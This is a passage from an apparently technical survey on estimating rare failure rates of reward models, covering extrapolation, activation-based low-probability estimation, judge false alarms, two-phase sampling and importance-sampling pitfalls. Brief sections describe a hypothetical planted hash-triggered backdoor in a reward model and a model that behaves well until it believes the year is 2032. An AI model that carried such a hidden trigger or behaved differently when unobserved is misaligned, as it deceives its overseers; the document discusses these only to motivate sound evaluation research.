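A developer could try the same training on a reward model, using the judge's verdicts to supply the risk scores. The training would need many verdicts, and it wouldn't make it easier to forecast a kind of mistake that never appeared among the training inputs. The estimate would also apply to the retrained reward model, so the developer would have to use that model instead of the original.

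### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation makes failures common by mixing the model with a less safe version of itself. At each token, it combines the logits of the two models:

mixed logits = α × (original model's logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logits).

At α = 1 the mixture is the original model. Failures become rarer as α rises towards 1, and once the failure rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly with α. The method measures the rate at several values of α where failures are still common and extends the line to α = 1.

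The method worked well on Qwen 3 4B and a copy of it whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The task was to identify, among harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as accurately as plain counting with up to 30 times as many responses. However, this only tested how well the method sorts requests, which it could do correctly even if every estimated rate were ten times too high.

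Extrapolating the line also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose the measured failure rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, so the line reaches one in 10,000 at α = 1. If the rate at α = 0.6 were actually 2%, the line should reach eight in 10,000 instead. An error of this size is quite likely with a sample of a hundred responses, which would contain only one or two failures at α = 0.6.

To study a reward model, an investigator could mix the policy with a copy trained to write convincing but flawed answers, and leave the reward model unchanged. At one cent per verdict, a hundred verdicts at each of ten mixing ratios would cost only $10. The line can still give the rate of the wrong failures, as a level function can. If the altered copy learned to pad its answers but wrote no more flawed proofs than the policy does, the line would give the rate for padded answers and miss the flawed proofs,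 which were a hundred times as common as padded answers in the earlier example.

### Fitting a model's activations

White-box methods can instead fit a distribution to a model's internal activations, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls activation extrapolation. In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, developed at ARC, the rare event is a particular token getting the highest logit.

The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, subtracts the highest logit from the target token's logit on each input. It treats the difference as normally distributed, estimates the mean and standard deviation, and calculates the probability that the difference reaches zero. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2.5, zero is 4.8 standard deviations away and the probability is eight in 10 million. A standard deviation 5% larger would triple that probability. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability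 Estimation in Language Models* reports that this baseline was barely better than the best constant guess. In a talk on the work, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains that normal distributions fitted to the logits described the bulk of the values but not the tails.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) was the better of the two. It works on the last activation, the vector from which the model computes its logits:

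1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last activation for each.
2. Rescale these vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, a step known as whitening.
3. Split each vector into a part a along one chosen direction and the remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and find the share of these n² synthetic vectors for which the target token ranks first.

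Sorting the a parts avoids checking the combinations one by one. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of real inputs that Wu and Hilton ran to get their true probabilities.

QLD assumes a and b are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the event requires an extreme a and an extreme b, each of which occurs on one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 contains six or seven of each, which gives about 43 combinations and an estimate of one in 100 million. This is correct if a and b are independent. But if one extreme a in 100 comes with an extreme b, the true rate is one in a million, and if the extremes never coincide, it is zero. The estimate is the same in all three cases, and a larger sample does not change it.

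How much QLD improves on counting also depends on the choice of direction. If a alone determined whether the target ranked first, the n² combinations would contain only n different values of a, and QLD would be no better than counting. ARC therefore looked for a direction in which a and b contribute about equally to whether the target ranks first. After some experiments, it chose the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the target rank first. This is the design point construction from FORM, applied to activations.

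*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces the recombination with adaptive multilevel splitting, in a method called GA-AMLS. Its level function is the target token's lead over the best other token. The method starts with 2,000 activation vectors. Each round keeps the 40% closest to the event, copies them, and moves the copies with 900 Markov chain steps, which can be small because activations are continuous. A one-in-100-million event takes about 20 rounds.

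The chain needs a formula for how likely each vector is, so the method fits one. It treats the whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Under the standard setting, used in the main experiments, a coordinate exceeds 5 about twice in 1,000 draws, compared with about three times in 10 million for a standard normal variable. On random hexadecimal strings, the hardest inputs, 11 of 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with normal tails, compared with one under the standard setting and none with still heavier tails. A formula that let several coordinates be extreme together also removed the one failure left under the standard setting. An investigator who didn't know the true probabilities would have had no direct way to choose among these settings.

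QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token. Which method scores better depends on how heavily the score penalises underestimates. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned zero, while QLD and GA-AMLS usually gave a nonzero estimate.

Repeating a run would not reveal these errors. Five runs of GA-AMLS on the same token typically gave estimates that differed by no more than about 25%, while the errors for different tokens were spread over factors of 5 to more than 1,000. The method is also slow, taking 408 seconds per token on the two-layer model compared with 1.3 for QLD. Some of the vectors it reaches may not correspond to any text, and nobody has tried it on a transformer with more than four layers.

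### Calculating from the weights

An even more ambitious approach uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer of a network transforms it. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each number.

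If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, each output of the first matrix is a weighted sum of them and is also normal, with a variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. The probability that it exceeds 3 follows directly. The nonlinear function then produces values that are no longer normal, and the next matrix mixes them. The method therefore describes each layer's values by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The method computes them layer by layer and drops those above a chosen order.

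Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events, using networks of width 256 with a final step that outputs 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. If p is the probability that the output is 1, counting with N samples does worse than guessing zero once p drops below 1/N, since a guess of zero always has a relative error of 1. With 5,695 samples, that threshold is about two in 10,000. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at around two in a million, a hundred times below the threshold. It beat every alternative they tried until p was around two in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below the threshold.

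These networks had random weights and four hidden layers. In separate tests of average outputs, the advantage over sampling shrank from a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues expect the advantage to return in wider networks. Trained networks are harder to handle because training gives the weights structure that a calculation based on randomness would miss. The calculation also needs a formula for the input distribution. Reward models are trained transformers that read text, so investigators cannot yet use the method on them, though the result shows that sampling can be beaten in principle.

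### Can such estimates work in general?

The main argument for these methods is that knowing a probability can be much easier than finding an example. ARC illustrates this with SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, so importance sampling and splitting would both return zero. But if we treat the output as random, the probability that a random input produces it is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

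A reward model could have a weakness of this type if someone planted it. Suppose it overrates any response whose hash begins with 40 zero bits. This happens about once in a trillion responses, and a response with 39 zero bits scores no higher than any other, so no level function can guide sampling toward the failures. An investigator who found this rule in the weights could calculate the failure rate immediately, but without finding it, they would learn nothing about the failures from the model's activations on ordinary responses.

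Hilton gives a less artificial case, a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, a tester would have to forge documents that convince the model of the date. With a good white-box method, it might be enough to randomise the details that testers can't get right, such as the name of the president, so that a tiny share of the documents would be convincing. If three neurons each responded to one detail, the method might reveal what would happen if all three fired together, even without a document that makes them do so.

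David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC, doubts that this can succeed. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he considers a model that fails if a prompt has three unusual properties at once, when each property occurs twice in 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the failure rate is eight in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on how often the properties occur together in the prompts people write, and studying the model's weights cannot reveal that.

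Matolcsi also objects that some of the questions look hopeless even when the input distribution is known exactly. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a particular threat. A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and it is hard to see how a calculation could add them up. The existing evidence was also weak, since QLD had performed worse than importance sampling and ARC's one mathematical result concerned a toy problem. Matolcsi wrote this before cumulant propagation had been shown to work on random networks with several layers.

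Matolcsi says ARC usually replies that its estimates only need to be as good as the model's own implicit knowledge. If nothing in the model reflects a link between two properties of the prompts, the estimate need not reflect it either. This may be a sensible standard for catching a model that plans to misbehave, since such a model must have some expectation of when it will have an opportunity. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC without finding a clear meaning for this standard. Even with a clear meaning, it would be the wrong standard for a reward model's accidental errors. A reward model that overrates a flawed proof does so because it has missed the flaw, so an estimate limited to what the model has learned could miss the flaw too.

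The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a more definite goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling. The goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Hilton's version is that any quantity random sampling can estimate should have a method that estimates it at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure. Hilton adds that the method may need advice that points out the structure, as with a planted weakness. The conjecture does not include a way to find that advice, and finding it may take most of the effort for a trained model. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director still calls the search for such explanations "an ambitious bet".

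### Score tails and error tails

Extrapolation is much better suited to a reward model's scores than to its errors. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) forecasts the best score among N responses from a much smaller sample. The method computes the mean and variance of the highest scores in that sample, then finds the normal distribution whose upper tail has the same mean and variance. If that distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is μ + σE(N), where E(N) is 3.24 for 1,000 responses and 4.86 for a million.

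Their plots of 5,000 scores for answers to a competition mathematics problem support the assumption. Most of the scores were distributed irregularly, but the highest ones closely followed a normal curve. They used the forecasts to decide which half-finished answers should get more samples, and got higher scores than best-of-N with the same amount of computation.

But the same scores are compatible with any number of errors. In an earlier example, one response in 100 scored above the threshold, and one in 10,000 of those was bad. If half of those high-scoring responses were bad instead, the rate of overrated answers would be 5,000 times higher, yet every score and every curve fitted to the scores could stay the same.

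The activations have the same limitation. A conventional reward model computes its score by multiplying each number in its last activation vector by a fixed weight and adding the results. "Score above the threshold" is therefore a condition on that vector with a flat boundary, and GA-AMLS could use the score as its level function. QLD would need a small change, because ARC's rule would select the direction that completely determines the score, leaving the remainder b with no effect and reducing QLD to plain counting. Using a direction at 45 degrees to that one would instead divide the score into two uncorrelated parts of equal variance. If both parts were normal and independent, 65,536 responses would reach scores nearly six standard deviations above the mean, instead of about 4.2.

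True quality is not in that vector. If a valid proof and a flawed one produce the same last activation, they get the same score, and no other calculation from that activation can distinguish them. An investigator could train a second readout to predict the judge's verdict from the activation, then look for responses where the prediction disagrees with the score. This might expose errors that the reward model has the information to avoid, but it would miss errors that occur because the activation lacks that information, probably including the flawed proof about primes.

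One way to account for quality is to use a language model as the reference judge and include its activations. ARC points out that a formally specified event can be quite complex, such as code that GPT-4 judges to contain a bug. A misjudgement could then be defined as a condition on the activations of the reward model and the judge, and QLD could recombine one model's activations with the other's.

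Independence is a very poor assumption here, because a reward model that works at all rarely gives high scores to bad answers. Suppose one response in 100 scores above the threshold and the judge considers one response in ten bad. If scores and verdicts were independent, one response in 1,000 would be an overrated bad answer. The true rate in the example is one in a million, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 1,000. To correct it, the investigator would have to know how often the reward model and the judge disagree at the top of the score range.

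## Deciding whether the reward model was wrong

In the reliability problems that Beck and Zuev describe, a program computes how a structure responds to an earthquake and checks whether the response exceeds a threshold. The engineer's model of the structure may be inaccurate, but the check is exact for that model. Deciding whether a reward model has failed requires a reference judge, whose verdicts cost more and are sometimes wrong. The earlier definitions of a misjudgement treat those verdicts as the truth. This is risky for rare failures, because the judge's mistakes can be far more common than the reward model's.

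### What a fallible judge reports

Suppose a reward model misjudges one response in 10,000. The judge catches 90% of these errors but also flags 1% of the responses that the reward model scored correctly. In a million responses, the judge flags 90 of the 100 errors and 9,999 correct scores, so about 99% of its flags are false alarms. The reported failure rate is 1.01%, about a hundred times the true rate and barely above the 1% that would be reported for a perfect reward model.

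For many tasks, 1% is optimistic. On the benchmarks described earlier, the best judges disagreed with the labels on about 10% of items. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for schools, flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model did not confirm 94% of these.

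Let c be the share of misjudgements that the judge catches, and f its false-alarm rate. If the true failure rate is p, the reported rate is

q = cp + f(1 − p), and therefore p = (q − f)/(c − f).

The second formula is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the example, it gives (1.0089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 0.01%, which is exactly the true rate.

The difficulty is that c and f also have to be estimated, by comparing the judge with people on a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and give its approximate variance. In the present notation it is

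[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² c(1 − c)/m₁ ] / (c − f)²,

where n is the number of responses that only the judge has checked, and the calibration set contains m₀ correctly scored responses and m₁ misjudgements. The uncertainty in c hardly matters, since 100 known misjudgements are enough to keep its contribution to the relative error near 3%. The uncertainty in f is the problem. If people check 10,000 correctly scored responses and find 100 false alarms, the standard error of f is 0.1 percentage points. That is ten times the failure rate itself, and the 95% interval for p runs from zero to about 0.23%, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

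Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 125 million human checks of correctly scored responses, compared with a million human judgements if people judged random responses themselves. Lee and colleagues' comparison of the two approaches implies that a judge that catches 90% of misjudgements saves human labels only if its false-alarm rate is below about 70% of the failure rate. They tested seven model judges on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although win rates near 50% are the easiest case for the correction.

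Small calibration sets can make the correction useless. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly judged three of 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the corrected estimate was set to zero whenever the reported rate fell below that. The correction also fails if the judge never reports a defect, because no reweighting can recover a failure rate from zero reports. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge caught about 20% of the known kinds of defect and reported none in one test.

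*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates p, c and f together and keeps c and f within ranges that the human labels support. This lowers the mean squared error by up to 9%, or by up to about 30% when the method also groups responses by the judge's confidence. These gains are useful when failures are common, but they are far too small to make up for a false-alarm rate 100 times the failure rate.

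The correction remains valid even if misjudgements are more common in the calibration set than in use, provided that c and f are the same in both, so an investigator could estimate c from a collection of known misjudgements. But the judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to judge biology answers and found that c − f was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Responses that earn undeserved high scores are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so error rates measured on ordinary responses may not apply to them.

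### Why importance sampling does not remove false alarms

Importance sampling shows the judge many more real failures. Suppose a proposal produces misjudgements on 20% of draws, in the right proportions. In 1,000 draws, the judge catches 180 of the 200 misjudgements and wrongly flags eight of the 800 correctly scored cases. Only eight of the 188 alarms, or about 4%, are now false.

The weights undo this improvement. Each real failure has a weight of 0.0005, while correctly scored responses have an average weight of 1.25. The 180 real failures therefore add 0.009% to the estimate and the eight false alarms add 1%, so the total is again 1.01%. In practice the weights of correctly scored responses are very uneven, so many runs will include no heavily weighted false alarm and their estimates will look accurate, while a few runs will give estimates that are far too high.

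Importance sampling makes it practical for people to check every alarm, since they would have to review only 188 responses. Removing the eight false alarms would leave an estimate of 0.009%, which is 10% too low because the judge missed 10% of the misjudgements. If people wrongly confirm 1% of false alarms, about 8% of runs will still include one, and a single false alarm of average weight adds 0.125% to the estimate, over 12 times the true rate. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the alarms with the largest weights.

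Pinterest estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, has a language model label them, and reweights the results. The risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples. When the estimate rises suddenly, experts review the violations that influence it most. Dobi and colleagues also tune the labelling prompt to minimise false alarms, because these can multiply a small rate many times over, while missed violations can lower the estimate only by the share missed.

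A proposal can also reduce the weighted false alarms by leaving out responses that cannot be failures, such as those that score below the threshold when the failures being counted are overrated bad answers. If one response in 100 scores above the threshold, a 1% false-alarm rate adds 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, to the reported rate. If the true rate is also one in 10,000, the reported rate is about twice the true rate instead of a hundred times.

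### Choosing a judge

People are the natural reference for human preference, but they disagree. In the helpfulness data described earlier, the ratings of a single response often spanned half the scale. Dobi and colleagues compared several kinds of labeller with a single trained reviewer, treating experts' decisions as correct. In one policy area, GPT-5.4 had a false-alarm rate 2.7 percentage points below the reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. A majority vote of three reviewers had a rate 1.9 points below the single reviewer's, which leaves at least 0.8%. If the reviewers had made mistakes independently, the rate would have fallen by about 2.5 points or more, so they probably tended to be wrong about the same items, and a majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of the reviewers share.

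A stronger language model costs less than human reviewers and can match them on some tasks. In the same policy area, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the single reviewer but caught 8 percentage points fewer of the violations. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports that an automated judge of harmful answers agreed with one author on 80% of 200 responses. In their importance-sampling work, Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful when a model flags it, so they estimate how often that model would flag an answer.

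Tuning can greatly reduce false alarms. At MagicSchool, Rohlfs and colleagues chose a judge model for each type of failure, rewrote the instructions to count only clear violations, and, for most types, reported a failure only if all of up to five repeated runs agreed. False alarms on their benchmark fell from about 4,000 to 45 in roughly 52,000 verdicts, or about one in 1,200. The tuned judges also caught all 570 deliberately blatant failures, but that doesn't show they would catch a subtler error, such as a convincing but flawed proof. Error rates can also change over time. When a vendor upgraded one judge model, the share of answers that passed the factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day.

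A "gold" reward model, like the one Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimisation, avoids these costs by standing in for the truth. It can judge 100 million cases, so an investigator can check a rare-event method against plain counting. Its verdicts count as correct by definition, so it raises no false alarms. However, the measured error rate is only the rate at which the reward model disagrees with the gold model. This can differ from the rate at which the reward model disagrees with people by as much as the share of cases on which the gold model and people disagree. If that share is 1%, a measured rate of one in a million is compatible with any true rate up to about 1%.

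Some tasks have answers that a program can check. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used executable tests to decide whether a language model's code had failed, with 1,024 labelled samples per estimate. Even with these reliable labels, its importance-sampling estimates were far too low where the proposal distribution had poor coverage, and far too high when a rare failure appeared once with a large weight.

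Automatic checks also make mistakes, which matter when the failure rate being measured is very low. If a program marks "0.5" wrong because the answer key has "1/2", a reward model that correctly gives the answer a high score appears to have overrated it. If this happens once in 10,000 answers and the true failure rate is one in a million, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about 100 to one. A person can usually recognise this kind of false alarm at a glance.

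The table gives only a rough idea of the failure rates that each judge can measure without further checks, because the false-alarm rates come from different tasks.

| Judge | False-alarm rate | Failure rates it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| One trained reviewer | At least 2.7% in one policy area | Several per cent or more |
| Majority of three reviewers | At least 0.8% in the same area | A few per cent or more |
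| Tuned panel of model runs | About 0.09% on one benchmark | Above about 1 in 1,000, for clear failures |
| Gold reward model | None, by definition | Any rate of disagreement with that model |
| Automatic check | Depends on the program and the answer key | Possibly 1 in 10,000 or below, if people review the alarms |

### Two-phase sampling

When reliable verdicts are expensive, a cheap screen can decide where to spend them. Two-phase sampling has four steps:

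1. Draw a large sample from the reference distribution and run the screen on all of it.
2. Divide the sample into flagged and unflagged responses.
3. Have the reference judge check a random selection from each group.
4. Multiply each group's failure rate by its share of the sample, and add the results.

Suppose an investigator can collect 2,000 labels for a sample of a million responses, 100 of which the reward model misjudged. The screen flags the 10,000 responses on which a second reward model disagrees with the first, including 80 of the misjudged ones. The investigator uses 1,500 labels on flagged responses and 500 on unflagged ones, and for now we assume that every label is correct.

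The 1,500 flagged responses contain about 12 misjudgements, a rate of 0.8%. Since 1% of the sample is flagged, this adds 0.8 in 10,000 to the estimate, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.4 in 10,000.

The screen missed the other 20 misjudgements, which are spread over 990,000 responses. The judge checks 500 of these responses, and there is a 99% chance that they include none of the 20. The estimate then stays near 0.8 in 10,000, which is 20% too low, and by the rule of three the total could be as high as about 60 in 10,000. In the remaining 1% of cases, the judge finds a misjudgement that the screen missed, and this single find adds 20 in 10,000 to the estimate, making it about 20 times too high.

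With no screen, labelling 2,000 random responses would find no misjudgements 82% of the time, and the upper bound would then be 15 in 10,000. Two-phase sampling therefore measures the failures that the screen can detect, but gives a weaker upper bound on the total. Overrated bad answers are an exception, because they all score above the reward model's own threshold, so using it as the screen misses none of them. If all 100 misjudgements were among 10,000 responses above the threshold, labelling 2,000 of those responses would find about 20 misjudgements, for a relative error of about 22%.

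Labeling errors would change these results. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the flagged group would have about 15 false alarms in addition to its 12 real failures, so more people should check all 27 reported failures. The 500 labels in the unflagged group would include about five false alarms, and accepting them would raise that group's estimated failure rate by about one percentage point.

A real screen may miss far more than a fifth of the failures. Broadwater and Broadwater sampled five answers to each of 5,694 prompts and found no failure for most of them. They then trained a classifier to predict which of these apparently safe prompts would fail at least once in 150 answers. The 10% of prompts it ranked highest included 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen 2.5 7B and 19% for Gemma 3n E4B. This is about twice what a random 10% would include, so the classifier helps to find failures, but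 an estimate based only on the top 10% would miss at least three quarters of the hidden failures.

### Active testing and prediction-powered inference

Active testing replaces the two groups with a separate sampling probability for each item. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced the method for ordinary machine-learning models. It starts with a fixed pool of N unlabelled items:

1. Use a surrogate to predict how large the tested model's error on each item will be.
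2. Draw an item with a probability Q that is higher when the predicted error is larger, and label it.
3. Update the surrogate if necessary, and repeat without replacing the items already drawn.
4. Average the observed errors with weights that correct for the uneven sampling.

When the labelled items are a small part of the pool, the weight is close to 1/(NQ), the usual importance weight for a pool of equally likely items. If the surrogate assigns a very low failure probability to an item that is actually a failure, Q is tiny and the weight is very large.

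Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that, for this reason, weighted versions of the method did no better than random sampling on language models. They instead sort the questions into five groups by how much a smaller model's answers differ in meaning when it answers each question ten times. They label somewhat more questions from the groups with less consistent answers, then average the results within each group and weight those averages by group size. This approach saved 23% of the labels on average.

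That saving is for benchmarks where errors are common, and it would hardly help in estimating a tail failure rate. Their allocation rule also gives no group more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. This avoids large weights, but it prevents labels from being concentrated as strongly as rare failures require. Even their largest benchmark, with 12,032 questions, would contain only about one failure at a rate of one in 10,000.

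Prediction-powered inference keeps the labelled sample random and uses the cheap judge to reduce the noise. People and the judge both check a small sample, and the judge alone checks a large one. In the version that Fiedler describes, the estimate is

(people's failure rate on the small sample) + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample).

If the judge labels a higher fraction of cases as failures in the large sample than in the small one, the small sample probably contained too few failures, and the second term corrects for this. The judge's bias cancels because it affects both samples equally. The number λ controls how strong the correction is.

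For rare failures, the gain again depends on false alarms. With the judge from the first example and λ = 1, the variance is about 100 times the variance from human labels alone. The best λ, 0.009, saves less than 1% of the labels. If the false-alarm rate were one in 100,000, the best λ would save 81% of them, but a relative error of 10% would still take about 190,000 human labels.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. It subtracts part of the error implied by the automated predictions and chooses items where the remainder is likely to be large. This improved estimates in regression and image classification. For a reward model, it would direct people to responses that the automated judge is likely to get wrong, but only if the surrogate can predict which responses those are.

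### Surrogates from engineering

Engineers have a similar shortage of expensive evaluations, although theirs are simulations. AK-MCS, which combines active learning, Kriging and Monte Carlo simulation, learns the boundary between safe and failing inputs. Kriging fits a smooth random function, called a Gaussian process, to the known results, which gives both a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ at every other point. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, describes the procedure:

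1. Draw at least a million inputs from the reference distribution, and run the expensive simulation on a dozen or more.
2. Fit the Gaussian process, with failure defined as a value at or below zero.
3. Find the input with the smallest |μ|/σ, whose classification is the least certain, and run the simulation on it.
4. Refit and repeat until the expected number of misclassified inputs is at most 2% of the number predicted to fail, twice in a row.
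5. Report the share of all the inputs that the Gaussian process predicts will fail.

An input with a prediction of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.2 has a prediction-to-uncertainty ratio of 1.5, which corresponds to a 7% chance of being on the wrong side of the boundary. In Yeh's two-variable problems, the limit was 120 simulations for a population of at least a million. But the surrogate's uncertainty is also a prediction and can be wrong. The estimate was too low in all 198 runs where the surrogate had not learned one of several separate kinds of failure. Seventeen of these runs still met the stopping rule, with estimates between 38% and 89% of the true probability.

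An investigator could apply AK-MCS to numerical representations of responses, using the judge's verdicts in place of simulations. The Gaussian process would rely on responses with similar representations having similar gaps between reward and quality, but one false claim in a proof can make those gaps very different. The model would also have to account for noise in the verdicts.

Multifidelity importance sampling requires less of the faster model. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) describes the usual version, in which the faster model classifies many inputs and the engineer fits a proposal distribution to the inputs it predicts will fail. The slower model then evaluates new draws from the proposal, and importance weights correct the result. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity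 methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) points out that a faster model can be systematically wrong and still be useful if its results rise and fall with those of the slower one.

For a reward model, the investigator could train a proposal on responses flagged by a judge that is cheap to run, then use a more reliable judge to decide which new draws are misjudgements. With the cheap judge from the first example, 99% of the training responses would be false alarms. A proposal that reproduced the training responses in the right proportions would produce misjudgements 0.9% of the time, 90 times as often as the policy. For a 10% relative error, the reliable judge would need to give about 11,000 verdicts, instead of a million when sampling from the policy. The estimate would omit the 10% of misjudgements that the cheap judge missed, and the reliable judge's own false-alarm rate would have to be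 well below 0.9%.

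## How an estimate can be wrong without showing it

Even a perfect judge cannot catch failures that never appear in the sample. Suppose a reward model overrates two kinds of bad answer, flawed proofs and padded answers, and the policy writes each kind once in two million responses, so the total failure rate is one in a million. An investigator who knows only about the flawed proofs trains a copy of the policy to write only those, with the same relative frequencies as the original policy. The proposal takes half its draws from this copy and half from the original, like the defensive mixtures described earlier.

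In 1,000 draws, about 500 are flawed proofs, each with a weight of one in a million, so the estimate is 0.5 in a million. Because these weights are all equal, the reported relative error is √((1 − 0.5)/(0.5 × 1,000)), or 3.2%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 0.53 in a million. The true rate is twice the estimate and more than 30 standard errors above it.

The effective sample size does not reveal the problem. It is 500 among the 500 failures, the highest possible value, although the true share is about two in a million. Another common check is whether the weights of all 1,000 draws average 1, but the missing padded answers change that average by only half a millionth.

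The estimator is still right on average, because the policy's half of the draws produces a padded answer about once in four million draws, and that answer has a weight of 2. About one run in 4,000 contains a padded answer and gives an estimate 2,000 times too high, while the other 3,999 give estimates 50% too low. The true relative error is about 3,160%, the same as for plain counting with 1,000 samples. A run of 100,000 draws would cut the reported error to 0.3% but still have a 98% chance of missing the padded answers.

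Rare-event estimates tend to be too low because every failure adds a positive amount to the estimate, so missing a kind of failure lowers it. Missing those failures also leaves out the large weights that would have raised the reported error.

### Aiming at the most likely failure

The same thing can happen when the investigator knows where the most likely failure is. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a standard normal variable X that causes failure if it is too high or too low. If the thresholds are 4.89 and −4.89, each of the two failures again has a probability of half in a million. The natural proposal distribution moves the mean to 4.89. With 1,000 samples, the estimate is half the true value, yet its estimated relative error is only about 7%. A draw below −4.89 would have a weight above 10¹⁵, but occurs only about once in 10²² draws.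 These rare draws make the true variance about 10¹⁶ times that of plain counting.

If the lower threshold were −3.9, the estimate would be almost 100 times too low, with the same reported error. If it were −9.8, the missed failures would be a negligible part of the total, so the estimate would be nearly correct, but its true variance would still be enormous. Arief and colleagues prove that when the lower threshold is −k times the upper one, for any k between 0 and 3, the true relative error grows exponentially as the thresholds move outwards. The reported error very probably grows much more slowly.

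Glasserman and Wang published counterexamples to this kind of importance sampling in 1997. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) cites them in explaining that sampling failures more often does not by itself make an estimate better than plain counting. The remedy is to divide the failures into regions, find the most likely failure in each, and sample from a mixture of proposals centred on these "dominating points". If the mixture includes all of them and the failure region meets some conditions on its shape, the variance stays under control. But if the system is a black box, the investigator can't be sure of having found them all.

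Arief and colleagues tested existing methods on a two-variable problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities down to 4 × 10⁻²⁴ and lower. The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal found only one of these points. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was usually below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which uses no proposal, gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy proposal made of two normal distributions worked well, but choosing it required knowing that two were needed.

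### Certified upper bounds

Deep-PrAE, the method developed in both papers, estimates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. It assumes that if an input fails, any input at least as extreme in every coordinate fails too. It follows that if the input (3, 2) is safe, so is every input in the box between it and the origin. The method uses these boxes as follows:

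1. Run the system on a batch of inputs from any rare-event sampler, and draw a box from the origin to each safe one.
2. Train a neural network to separate failures from safe inputs, then make it more cautious until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes.
3. Find all the dominating points of the remaining region by repeated optimisation.
4. Estimate the probability of that region by importance sampling, with a proposal centred on each point.

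The remaining region contains every failure, so its probability is at least the failure rate. A poorly trained network makes the bound looser but leaves it valid. The boxes also work without a network, but their jagged outline creates many unnecessary dominating points. In a test with 15 random inputs, in which a self-driving car followed another vehicle, the boxes alone gave 5,644 dominating points and the network gave 42.

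The guarantee depends on the assumption about extremes, which text does not satisfy. Adding a sentence to a flawed proof can make it worse or repair it, and there is no obvious way to rank proofs by how extreme they are. Arief and colleagues suggest that a learned mapping could give other problems the required structure, but nobody has shown this for a reward model's errors.

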